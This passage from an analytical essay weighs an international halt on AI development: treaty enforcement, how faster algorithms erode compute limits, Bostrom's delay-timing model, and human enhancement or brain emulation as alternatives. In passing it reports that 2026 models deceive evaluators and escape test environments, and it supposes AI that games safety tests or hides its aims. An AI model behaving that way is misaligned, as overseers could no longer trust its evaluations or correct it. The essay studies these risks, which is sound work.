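Some countries would presumably refuse to join. The draft would deny them AI chips and the equipment to make them, while members could keep their chips if they accepted supervision, which gives most countries a reason to sign. Taiwan makes most of the chips but could not easily become a member alongside China. It isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities through a separate arrangement. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement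 for chips.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without ever signing, and North Korea did so after leaving. Four failures in half a century is a decent record for nuclear weapons, but an AI halt would have to avoid even a single failure if one misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.

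Withdrawal may be the hardest problem to solve. The draft keeps existing chips in use because of the benefits they bring, so a country that withdrew would already have the data centres it needed. Scher and colleagues consider dismantling the chips and the factories, which would leave a withdrawing country needing perhaps a decade or more to rebuild and give others time to react. They reject this as too costly and rely instead on close monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement.

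Changes of government add to the risk. The United States has withdrawn from two treaties that the draft borrows from, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. But each treaty lasted about 30 years, longer than most advocates of a halt are asking for.

### How better algorithms erode the limits

Training methods are improving very quickly, but the reassuring numbers for hidden sites were calculated as if they weren't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. To separate the effect of better software from that of bigger computers, Epoch AI combines the trend in model capabilities with data on how much computing went into each model, and estimates statistically how much of the improvement came from extra computing.

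A sixfold gain each year compounds to a 216-fold gain over three years. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives 27-fold. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10^26 operations at the start of a halt, assuming research continues.

| Years into the halt | Operations needed at a threefold yearly gain | Operations needed at a sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
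| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

A model that at first needs 100 times the compute the main limit allows would come within the limit after about two and a half years at the sixfold pace, or a little over four years at the threefold pace. After three years at the sixfold pace, 100 hidden chips could train it in less than two months, and 16 chips, which their owner wouldn't have to declare, could train it in about 11 months.

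Carlsmith makes the same point about a secret project competing with a paused leader. Using a figure close to the threefold one, he calculates that a project with 10% of the leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. With the sixfold figure, these times fall to about 15 and 31 months.

Kaplan's statement makes the problem look worse. He also wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of the computing Claude models needed have typically been too high. If those estimates are too high for recent models in particular, outsiders have attributed progress to more computing when it came from better methods, and the true yearly gain from better methods could be more than sixfold.

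The limit may also hold for longer than this calculation suggests. The Claude models of 2026 haven't taken over the world, so the model to worry about is a more capable one, and nobody knows how much computing it would need. If it needed 10^28 operations with today's methods, the sixfold pace would bring it under the limit in about five years instead of two and a half. The technical body could also lower the limits as methods improved, but each reduction would mean searching for smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that if the trend continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

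### Would a halt slow the research too?

Carlsmith expects a halt to slow algorithmic progress because companies would disband their teams, journals would stop publishing the results, and nobody could test new methods on the largest clusters. Kaplan supports him on the importance of experiments, calling computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

This is surely right about the direction of the effect, but its size depends on how much research slows. If research ran at half its present speed, the model that takes 10^26 operations would fit under the limit after about five years instead of two and a half. At a quarter of the speed it would take about ten years, and at a tenth about 26. To keep this limit meaningful for 20 years, a halt would have to cut the speed of research by around 87%.

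A cut of that size doesn't seem impossible. Most researchers would obey the law, and most of the computing they use today would be under inspection. Scientists have accepted limits before, as in 1975, when biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombined DNA. But a few things count against it:

- Progress can come in jumps. An earlier paper by Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. A small secret team might find something similar.
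- Some useful experiments are small. The automated alignment researchers needed only one chip for each test, and agents could presumably look for better training methods in much the same way.
- Existing models can replace some of the missing staff. Tracking a few thousand people was a better safeguard in 2025, when AI did much less of the research.

Hidden research by states might do the most damage, because suspicion alone could restart the race. Even if both governments kept their promises about chips, neither could be sure that the other had stopped looking for better algorithms, so each would have a reason to continue in secret. Carlsmith fears that this would shorten a halt or stop countries from agreeing to one. He adds that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing such research would be much more frightening than monitoring data centres.

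He also sees a difficulty in resuming development after a halt. A halt meant to buy time for alignment has to let some research continue, and someone has to decide when a new system is safe enough to build. Within one country, a regulator can read a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors. An international body would have Chinese and American staff, and each government would assume that whatever it revealed would leak to the other. Leaked methods would help any secret project. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers would have to show inspectors all their training code and data before any medium-sized training run. The draft would also restrict these runs to listed techniques. That reduces the risk from leaks, since inspectors should see nothing new, but it also limits what alignment researchers could try.

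Overall, Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, but he is much more doubtful about decades. The numbers fit that judgement fairly well, since preventing it for a few years is plausible even if research slows only moderately, while preventing it for 20 years requires almost all research to stop.

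### Finding the will and making it last

People who disagree about a halt may disagree about whether governments will ever want one, or about how long it would last if they did. A person's view on one question doesn't determine their view on the other.

Scher and colleagues think the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet but would follow if leaders understood the danger. They want governments to prepare for a halt of decades, though they admit it may not last that long. Ord is also hopeful, provided that progress is gradual, but Amodei calls a halt infeasible. Carlsmith considers a serious international effort unlikely but possible. He argues for judging it by how much additional effort can raise its chance of success, compared with what the same effort could achieve elsewhere, rather than by the chance itself.

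How long people expect a halt to last has more influence on what they want to do with it. Someone who expects a three-year halt will want to use it for alignment research, probably with a lot of help from AI, because little else could be finished in time. That is roughly Carlsmith's position, and why he objects to a halt that forbids work on real AI systems. People who expect 20 or 30 years can wait for Kosoy's mathematics or for enhanced humans. Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on enhancement, so they have to be optimistic about enforcement as well as political will.

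## How long a delay is worth its cost?

If the United States and China agree on a halt and it holds, somebody has to decide when to end it. People die every year of diseases that an aligned superintelligence might cure, and every year brings some chance of a nuclear war or engineered pandemic that it might prevent. Another year of delay is worthwhile only if it makes superintelligence safer by enough to outweigh those deaths and risks.

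Whether to wait therefore depends on how far the risk falls with each year of delay, and a high risk alone is not a reason to wait. If the chance of catastrophe is 90% now and will still be 90% in ten years, waiting gains people only those ten years. But waiting is an easy choice if the chance is 20% and a year of research would halve it.

### Bostrom's timing model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made these risks widely known, has worked out in the most detail how long a delay is worthwhile. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares these people to a patient with severe heart disease who needs a dangerous operation. The patient may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon, but could die in the meantime.

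His basic model makes four assumptions:

- Until launch, people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year (m0 = 1/40), so they have 40 years left on average.
- After a successful launch, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old (m1 = 1/1,400), and so 1,400 years left on average.
- A failed launch kills everyone immediately.
- The chance of failure starts at p0 and falls by a fixed fraction, g, each year.

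With r = −ln(1 − g), the launch date that gives people the longest expected lives is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

or immediately, if the result is negative. For example, take a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year. Then r is about 0.105 and the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. A fifth of the people alive at the start have died by then. Even so, the average expected life is about 910 years, compared with 700 for launching at once and 40 for never launching.

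Rearranging the formula shows that people should launch once the risk falls to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). The starting risk affects how long it takes to reach that level, but not the level itself. The waits in the table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column comes from the rearranged formula.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
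|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the first row, where waiting doesn't reduce the risk, launching now gives people alive today longer lives on average at any risk below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth slightly more than 40 years. Very fast progress in reducing the risk also favors a short wait, since researchers soon finish the work. Long waits make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

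The results for slow progress are sensitive to other assumptions, though. If people value each year of life 3% less for every year it lies in the future, the best wait for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait returns to zero. When the risk falls by 50% a year, the same two changes alter the wait by less than a year.

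### The case for pausing late

Bostrom thinks researchers will improve safety fastest just after AGI exists, when they can study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his more detailed scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk is 50% now and falls by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The best pause is 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 20%. Even if the present risk were 99%, the best pause would be only 5.7 years.

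If people in this scenario could also choose when AGI arrives, and the present risk were 50%, they would skip the five years and go straight to the pause. Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Most of the result depends on the assumed burst of progress after AGI arrives. Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model, so that developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. When developers don't know the initial risk, this lengthens the average pause in the five-year scenario from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. But in his model, a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail, which may not be true of an AI that recognises tests and behaves well during them.

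### How much safer must each year make AI?

Carlsmith accepts the general approach but thinks a 2.5% annual death rate is much too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives almost the same rate. His 2.5% comes from spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years, whereas most people die old and much of the world is young. For a delay of a few years, 0.75% is the better number, but over several decades it becomes too low because the people alive now will age.

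The equivalent number for humanity is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. Carlsmith uses 0.1%, or roughly 10% over a century.

These figures give a break-even point. Call the present AI risk p and the yearly loss from waiting d. If safe superintelligence would end that loss completely, another year is worthwhile when it lowers AI risk by more than

d(1 − p) / (1 − d)

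The 1 − p is there because people who die during the wait miss out only if the launch would have worked. The table's last column uses the earlier example of a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year.

| Yearly loss from waiting | Fall needed when AI risk is 50% | Fall needed when AI risk is 10% | Best launch date in the earlier example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 1.3 percentage points | 2.3 points | After 9 years, at 19% risk |
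| 0.75% (actual death rate) | 0.38 points | 0.68 points | After 20 years, at 6% risk |
| 0.1% (other existential risks) | 0.05 points | 0.09 points | After 38 years, at 0.9% risk |

Correcting the death rate alone roughly doubles the wait, although the ageing of today's population would bring the true answer somewhat below 20 years. At 50% risk, a year of research that removed just a hundredth of the danger would more than justify the deaths during the delay. Carlsmith thinks this should be quite easy to achieve for several years, though maybe not for decades.

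The calculation gives less support to people who would halt AI no matter how low the risk. At 1% risk, a year's delay would have to remove about three quarters of the remaining danger to benefit people alive today. Carlsmith criticises advocates who demand something like a formal proof of safety before ending a halt, because other risks continue during the wait.

### Present people and future generations

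The 0.1% row applies to people who care most about humanity's long-term survival, since on their view the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy civilisation first. If AGI already exists, carries a 50% risk and becomes safer on Bostrom's schedule, the best pause is again 1.3 years for people alive today, but about 78 years with a yearly loss of 0.1%. The pause is so long because cutting the remaining risk by even 2% a year outweighs that loss until the risk is below 5%.

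Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and concludes that an ideal halt would last at least a few years, and possibly much longer. His main doubt is whether other dangers would grow during the halt, for instance if AI made biological weapons easier to build. If those dangers reached 1% a year, the 38-year wait in the table would shrink to about 17 years.

Bostrom deferred analysis that includes future generations to later work, and critics have attacked him for it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström worries that policymakers will take the calculations literally. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these odds in return for a very long life. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that living people care about humanity's future, so a model of their interests should include it. Bostrom replied that he was working out one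 moral view and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations. But this only shows that people give the future less weight, and extinction is so large a loss that even a small weight could change the answer.

Another argument, made in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, is that we should ignore the distant future because nobody can predict that far ahead. The paper says nobody would accept a catastrophic war because someone had calculated that it would bring great benefits over the next billion years. This is a good reason to distrust precise estimates of the future's value, but a weaker reason to ignore extinction, which would happen soon and would also kill everyone alive.

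In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that rushing to build such AI would not help sick and dying people. They think these people have a better chance with ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools and brain preservation, which means storing a person's brain until medicine can revive them. Bostrom agrees that life-extending treatments would make a longer delay worthwhile. Carlsmith is less hopeful about preservation. He thinks the chance of revival is far below 50%, and that even a 50% chance would only halve the harm of waiting.

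### Would a halt backfire?

These calculations assume that a halt only buys time. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that it would also make AI more dangerous. One of her reasons was that work would move to less careful countries. A halt that everyone observed would prevent that, but her other main objections would still apply.

The first is that alignment research needs powerful models. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers with nothing more powerful than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. She compared this to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and, in her view, produced little useful work and some misleading theory.

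The objection that a pause would leave researchers too little to study was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Models in 2026 deceive evaluators and break out of test environments, so researchers would have plenty to study if capabilities stopped rising. Bostrom's late pause answers the objection more fully, since it starts once the system that matters exists. Carlsmith prefers continuing restraint to one long pause, with developers moving to the next level of capability whenever they can show that it is safe.

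Belrose's second worry is an overhang, in which computers keep improving during a halt and AI leaps ahead when it ends. She expected the computing power available for a given price to double every two and a half years, so it would grow 16-fold in a decade. Algorithms improve much faster. Carlsmith uses an older rate, at which the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months. At that rate, less than three years of software progress would match the decade's hardware gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a sixfold software gain each year, which would match it in about a year and a half. Algorithms could therefore cause a much bigger jump. If research on them continued at half speed for ten years, the computing needed would fall about 180-fold at the older rate and almost 8,000-fold at the newer one.

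Governments could release the extra capability from an overhang in stages, but only if they ended the halt deliberately. A halt that collapsed after ten years would be much more dangerous than one that ended on schedule. A one-year pause would create little overhang, however it ended.

Finally, Belrose feared that a global authority strong enough to enforce a halt could become a permanent tyranny. Concentrated power is also Carlsmith's most important worry about halts. He notes that a regulator needn't own what it regulates. The US aviation authority, for example, certifies aircraft without building any. This separation is harder to keep between countries, where one dominant state or a single joint project might control both the rules and the AI. Several independent oversight bodies and laws that expire unless renewed would help prevent this. An unrestrained race could also concentrate power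 in the company or country that won.

How much this objection should count depends on how high AI risk is without a halt. Suppose setting up a halt carries a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, and treat tyranny as being as bad as extinction. If AI risk is also 5%, the halt can't be worth it, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. If AI risk is 50%, lowering it by three percentage points is more than enough to make up for the risk of tyranny.

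### Who should want which kind of delay?

Opposing any halt makes most sense for people who think AI risk is already low or that enforcing a halt would be worse than the risk. Belrose was optimistic about alignment and expected a global halt to do more harm than good.

A short, late pause suits people who mainly want to help those alive today and expect to learn quickly from a finished system. It also suits people who care about future generations but doubt that a halt can last more than a few years. They have a reason not to pause too early because, Bostrom warns, a pause that seems pointless could make people less willing to pause again. In the simplest version, the leading developer works on safety until its rivals catch up. But Bostrom puts that lead at a few months, shorter than most of the pauses in his model. Rivals would probably have to stop together, and he suggests that the United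 States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period.

A long halt is best for people who give future generations a lot of weight and expect safety to keep improving slowly. MIRI's leaders also want one, although they expect today's researchers to make little progress. In Bostrom's model, if safety doesn't improve, an immediate launch is best even at 90% risk. But MIRI's leaders hope the risk will fall a lot later, once enhanced humans take over the research.

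The hope that enhanced researchers can reduce the risk from AI could justify a long halt even for people alive today. At the death rate Bostrom uses, nearly half of them would die during a 25-year halt. But if the risk starts at 90%, the halt would still raise their average life expectancy as long as enhanced researchers can bring the risk below about 84%.

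## Could enhanced humans or brain emulations take AI's place in time?

A halt of several decades makes sense only if somebody at the end of it can do what today's researchers can't. Yudkowsky, Soares and Benson-Tilsen hope that enhanced humans will be able to. Whole brain emulations are another candidate. But dangerous AI may arrive before either is ready, and nobody knows how far to trust a mind much more capable than any so far.

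### Why smarter people might solve alignment

In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had learned how to make gold. Most sciences can recover from such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them, but alignment has to work on the first critical try.

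Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein as evidence that people can do better. He worked out general relativity from very little data, decades before satellite clocks showed the effects it predicts. They imagine people a step or two beyond him, who would notice when they were rationalising and would expect an idea to work only when it actually would. These people would have to design a superintelligence that had the right aims from the start, rather than outwit one.

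More intelligence probably wouldn't bring this much self-knowledge. Newton was as brilliant as Einstein, yet he spent decades on alchemy. Benson-Tilsen accepts that wisdom, sanity and philosophical insight are probably harder to enhance than intelligence, so he wants to enhance many people so that some will have these other qualities by luck.

Enhanced people might also help without solving alignment. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that enhanced people would be better at designing treaties and institutions. They might speed up medicine and science so much that there would be less reason to rush to build superhuman AI.

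Yudkowsky and Soares put a shutdown first because they think even a large group of enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment.

### Is a year of enhancement worth a year of delay?

Benson-Tilsen claims that producing enhanced humans a year sooner can be worth as much as extending a pause on AI by a year. Suppose only enhanced humans can prevent a catastrophe, and they do so as soon as they are ready. The outcome then depends only on whether they are ready before dangerous AI arrives, and either change makes them ready a year earlier relative to AI's arrival.

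The value of that year depends on how soon AI is likely to arrive. If AI has a chance h of arriving each year, the chance that it has not arrived after T years is (1 − h)^T. Benson-Tilsen's main example uses a 5% yearly chance, which gives a median arrival time of just under 14 years. Having enhanced humans ready in year 40 instead of year 50 then lowers the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points (0.95^40 − 0.95^50). With a 10% yearly chance, the reduction is about one point, and with 30% it is practically zero.

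The claim also needs some conditions that may not hold:

- Enhanced humans must be the only way out. If ordinary researchers could also solve alignment, a delay would help them too, but faster enhancement wouldn't.
- They must succeed almost at once. If they need 20 years of work, the relevant date is the end of that work, and a halt has to last until then.
- The change must be small. A treaty could delay AI by 20 years, whereas no amount of funding can take 20 years off a plan that includes a childhood.

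So the claim is a good reason to start enhancement research early if a long halt looks possible, but it is little help to someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years and no halt.

### Choosing among embryos

Fertility clinics can already take a few cells from a five- to seven-day-old embryo and read its DNA. A polygenic score adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with a trait in large studies. Parents can then choose the embryo with the best score. Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues (2024), in *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, counted three American companies that offered such screening for diseases. One of them had served at most a few hundred couples.

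Professional societies have warned that polygenic embryo screening is not ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. Differences between embryos are often small. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined breast cancer scores and found that the embryo with the best score and the one that looked healthiest were typically only 10–12 points apart in the score rankings.

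Parents could use the same procedure to select for intelligence. The average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

i(n) × r × σ

Here i(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 embryos. r is the correlation between the score and intelligence within a family, and σ is the spread among siblings.

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard genetic model in which siblings' scores have half the variance of scores in the whole population. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points in the population, so the standard deviation among siblings is 15/√2, or about 10.6 points.

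Estimates of r differ a lot. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* (Lin et al., 2025) compared non-identical twins in England and Wales and found an r of 0.15 between a polygenic score and general ability in adulthood. Among unrelated people r was 0.30, but some of that predictive power comes from differences between families, which can't help parents choose between their own embryos.

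A company that sells a score reports a much higher correlation within families, about 0.45 after correcting for errors in short intelligence tests. It has kept its method secret, so outsiders can't fully check the result. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that a score based on common variants could explain at most 14% of the variation in IQ within families, which is a correlation of about 0.37. That ceiling would be higher if the original studies had used better tests, so the company's figure isn't impossible.

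The table shows the average gain in IQ points for each value.

| Embryos | i(n) | r = 0.15 (twin study) | r = 0.37 (estimated ceiling) | r = 0.45 (company's figure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.2 | 12.7 | 15.5 |

Choosing from more embryos soon adds little, because a new embryo helps only if it scores higher than the best so far, and very high scores are rare. Going from 10 embryos to 1,000 roughly doubles the gain, or multiplies it by 1.7 under the simpler approximation that Karavani and colleagues used. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos, so even 40 would take about eight cycles.

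A more accurate genetic score would increase the gain from embryo selection, but only to a limit. Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in general ability to genes, so a score that captured all of the genetic variation would correlate with ability at about r = 0.71. Choosing the best of 10 embryos with that score would gain 11 or 12 IQ points.

These are also only averages. Karavani and colleagues considered a score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ, several times as much as their actual score did. If average parents used it to choose among 10 embryos, their child would have an expected IQ of 106 but could easily end up anywhere from 88 to 125. About one in four of these children would still be below the population average. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* adds that parents who select for several traits at once gain much less on each.

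A small average gain could still matter if very many parents took part. Among 100,000 ordinary children, about 135 have an IQ above 145. An average gain of six points would raise that to about 470, if the spread stayed the same. Additional talented researchers would be useful, but hardly any would be smarter than the smartest people alive today. They would also come late, since a child conceived in 2027 would start a research career around 2050.

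### Repeated selection and editing

Repeated selection avoids the limits of a single family. Scientists would take cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. They could go through many generations in the laboratory before any child was born. If each of ten rounds added six points, the total gain would be 60.

In practice, later rounds of selection would probably add less, because selection uses up some of the genetic variation and the scores become less accurate. As Capalbo and colleagues explain, most variants in a score are only markers that lie near the unknown variants that cause the effect. DNA reshuffles in every generation, which gradually separates the markers from the causal variants.

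The missing technology is a way to make human eggs and sperm from other cells. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who assessed the whole plan in 2025, wrote that scientists had done this in mice but not yet in humans. Millidge expects the full process to take 15–30 years to reach large-scale use, and the first children to take about 20 more to grow up. Adding some years for them to do their research gives a total of 40–50 years.

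Benson-Tilsen is more hopeful because fertility doctors, geneticists and stem-cell biologists already work on most of the parts for other reasons. Many parents with no interest in IQ would like to lower their children's risk of disease. One developer of gene-editing methods estimated in 2025 that the technology could be ready in five to eight years. Even if that is right, the first children would not reach 20 until the early 2050s.

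Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells that will become eggs and sperm. Babies had already been born from edited embryos when Karavani and colleagues wrote in 2019. But intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and making many accurate edits in one cell is still a major challenge. Editing also requires knowing more precisely than selection does which variants affect intelligence. Embryos can be selected using markers that are usually inherited along with those variants, but editing a marker alone does nothing.

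The same developer counted about 20,000 relevant variants and calculated that a person with the best combination would have a predicted IQ of 1,700. He conceded that such a person probably couldn't exist, because the calculation ignores limits such as the size of the birth canal. He still thought that existing data could produce people smarter than anyone who has ever lived, and pointed out that breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. The chickens at least show that selection can go far outside the natural range, but they also have serious health problems, which he blames on breeders who cared too little about health.

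### Changing adult brains

An enhanced adult could start work without a 20-year wait. But to edit the genes in an adult brain, doctors would have to get the editing tools past the blood-brain barrier and into a very large number of cells without provoking the immune system. Many of the relevant genes have also had their main effect by adulthood. Carl Shulman, who published early estimates of the effects of embryo selection with Bostrom, made this point in a 2023 comment under *We have to Upgrade*, a LessWrong post in favour of enhancement. He wrote that much of the variation in ability comes from early brain development.

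Benson-Tilsen thinks the lack of data is just as serious. Researchers who study embryos can learn from the genes and abilities of people already alive, but a researcher who tries something new on an adult may wait a year for one result, and practice at the tests could distort it. Animal studies help little because nobody has a good way to measure the relevant kind of intelligence in animals. He expects adult enhancement to take decades without a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If such a programme existed, he would probably leave his own work to join it.

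Brain implants use electrodes to record from neurons and stimulate them. The implant that the company Neuralink first put into a person in 2024 has only about 1,000 electrodes, while the brain has tens of billions of neurons. Benson-Tilsen estimates that each tenfold increase in electrodes could take years, and that a large gain in intelligence might need several such increases. Shulman doubts that more electrodes would help much, because slow thinking limits people more than slow communication does. He suggests that implants might instead be used to show whether American and Chinese leaders are telling the truth about a treaty.

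*We have to Upgrade* guessed in 2023 that upgrades were about 15 years away and that humans would lose control of AI in about six. A commenter thought even 15 years was far too optimistic, because it could take that long just to test a method properly in people, even if it already worked in chimpanzees. The late 2030s therefore look like the earliest plausible date for either method in adults, and the 2040s or later seem more likely.

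### Whole brain emulation

To emulate a brain, scientists would have to scan its structure in great detail, work out how each part behaves and changes with experience, and reproduce all of this in software. They have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, but the map doesn't show how each neuron behaves. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* concludes that recording a whole human brain at the level of single cells will probably never be possible, for physical and ethical reasons. It recommends emulating small animals first and learning to infer what a cell does from how it looks.

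A successful brain emulation would be easy to copy and speed up, and it would need no childhood. Shulman considers emulation much more powerful than an implant. Benson-Tilsen agrees that emulation would work but expects it to take longer than genetic enhancement, so it would arrive in the 2050s or later.

He also thinks research on emulation is very dangerous, because scientists would learn how parts of the brain work long before they could copy a whole person. If they discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, AI companies could use that at once, while the emulation project still lacked the parts that make a person kind or cautious. Progress towards emulation would therefore make the world more dangerous until the project was almost finished. In his comment, Shulman likewise warned that AI based on neuroscience could arrive before the first emulated person.

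Machine learning might fill the gaps in an emulation, but that could make things worse. Scientists could train the missing parts until the system did well on tests, even if it didn't work as a human brain does. It might behave like the original person for half a minute and then slowly turn into something else. The more of the emulation that came from training, the less reason there would be to assume that it kept the person's motives.

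AI companies have made rapid progress without much help from neuroscience, so a partial emulation may now have less to add to AI than it once did. The danger that emulation research will advance AI would be greatest during a halt, when inspectors would be watching AI laboratories but neuroscientists could discover better algorithms by accident. Keeping an emulation project secret until it succeeded would avoid this, but the project would probably need too many people for too long to stay hidden. Mapping the brain's wiring without studying how it learns might be safer.

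### Could anyone trust the enhanced?

Kosoy has three objections to relying on enhanced humans. First, Kosoy thinks enhancing adults looks harder than solving alignment, while enhancing embryos would take too long. Second, the necessary experiments on people are probably illegal in most countries, and changing those laws would also take time. Third, nobody understands the brain well enough to know that a large increase in intelligence would leave a person's values unchanged. People whose values had changed would have reason to hide it, so Kosoy fears that humanity might hand its future to a race of superintelligent psychopaths.

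Millidge goes further and argues that aligning enhanced humans would be harder than aligning AI. People already have selfish drives, some of them scheme, and power tends to make people worse. Developers can copy an AI, test it thousands of times, read some of its internal activity, retrain it and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong, but they can do none of this with a person. Testing how a set of genes affects someone's character takes 20 years, and each person is different, so success with one is weak evidence about the next. If the tests went badly, it would also be much harder to know what to do, because a company can delete an AI that plots against it but society can't do the same with a group of brilliant sociopaths.

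Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brain design and emotions as everyone else. An AI that talks like a person may be very different underneath. They would choose visibly kind people, enhance them slowly and have them work in an institution with good checks and incentives. They admit that a power grab is a reasonable worry.

Part of the disagreement is about how far enhancement would go. Millidge imagines people with IQs of 300 or more, and calculates that a trillion dollars a year might produce ten million of them annually. Society would soon depend on them. A small group of people slightly smarter than Einstein would have less power and be much more like people whom others already know how to judge. Kosoy's worry about changed values also applies more strongly to larger enhancements.

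Modest enhancement doesn't remove the danger, because this group would design a superintelligence, and one untrustworthy member could do great harm even with an IQ no higher than von Neumann's. But the variety that Millidge sees as a problem might help. If every copy of an AI has the same hidden flaw, none of them will report it, whereas a group of different people is less likely to share the same flaw.

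Millidge's comparison is most convincing for mistakes that people can correct. The ability to retrain an AI is a great advantage if developers can see what is wrong with it, but much less of one if the AI hides its aims. In 2026, developers were still finding behaviour they couldn't explain. Humans are hard to inspect too, but people have long experience of judging whom to trust. Modest human enhancement therefore seems safer to someone who expects AI to conceal its motives well, though that advantage shrinks as enhancement becomes more extreme.

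### Enhancement cannot keep pace with AI

*We have to Upgrade* proposes that humans merge with machines and become superintelligent. Shulman replies that this would keep humans competitive for a few weeks or months at most. AI would keep improving while the human part stayed much the same, until the AI was doing nearly all the thinking. He concludes that enhancement can help mainly by improving early decisions, such as how to align the first very capable AI.

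This is a strong objection to any plan in which enhanced humans compete with AI indefinitely, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't propose that. They want enhanced people to make the kind of early decision Shulman has in mind, before anyone builds a superintelligence. They disagree with Shulman about timing. He thinks genetic methods matter only if AI is decades away, and he would rather ask an early, trustworthy AGI to develop brain emulation. That would be very fast, but somebody would have to align the AGI first.

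### How long would AI have to wait?

Even the faster genetic methods need about 35 years: five for development, 20 for the children to grow up and perhaps ten for them to do the research. Adult enhancement might take 15 years if everything went well, and Millidge's slower estimate for genetic methods is about 50. The table shows the chance that nobody has built dangerous AI by the end of each period, using the same formula as before.

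| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | No AI after 15 years | After 35 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 21% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 46% | 17% | 8% |
| 2% | 74% | 49% | 36% |
| 1% | 86% | 70% | 61% |

Without a halt to AI development, a 5% chance of AGI arriving each year would give enhanced children about a one in six chance of being ready first. That rate is slightly lower than Ord's forecast implies. The shortest forecasts imply a rate above 20%, which would give the children almost no chance. Benson-Tilsen argued in 2026 that nobody should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. But even that limit works out to about 10% a year, and at that rate genetic enhancement would be very unlikely to be ready in time.

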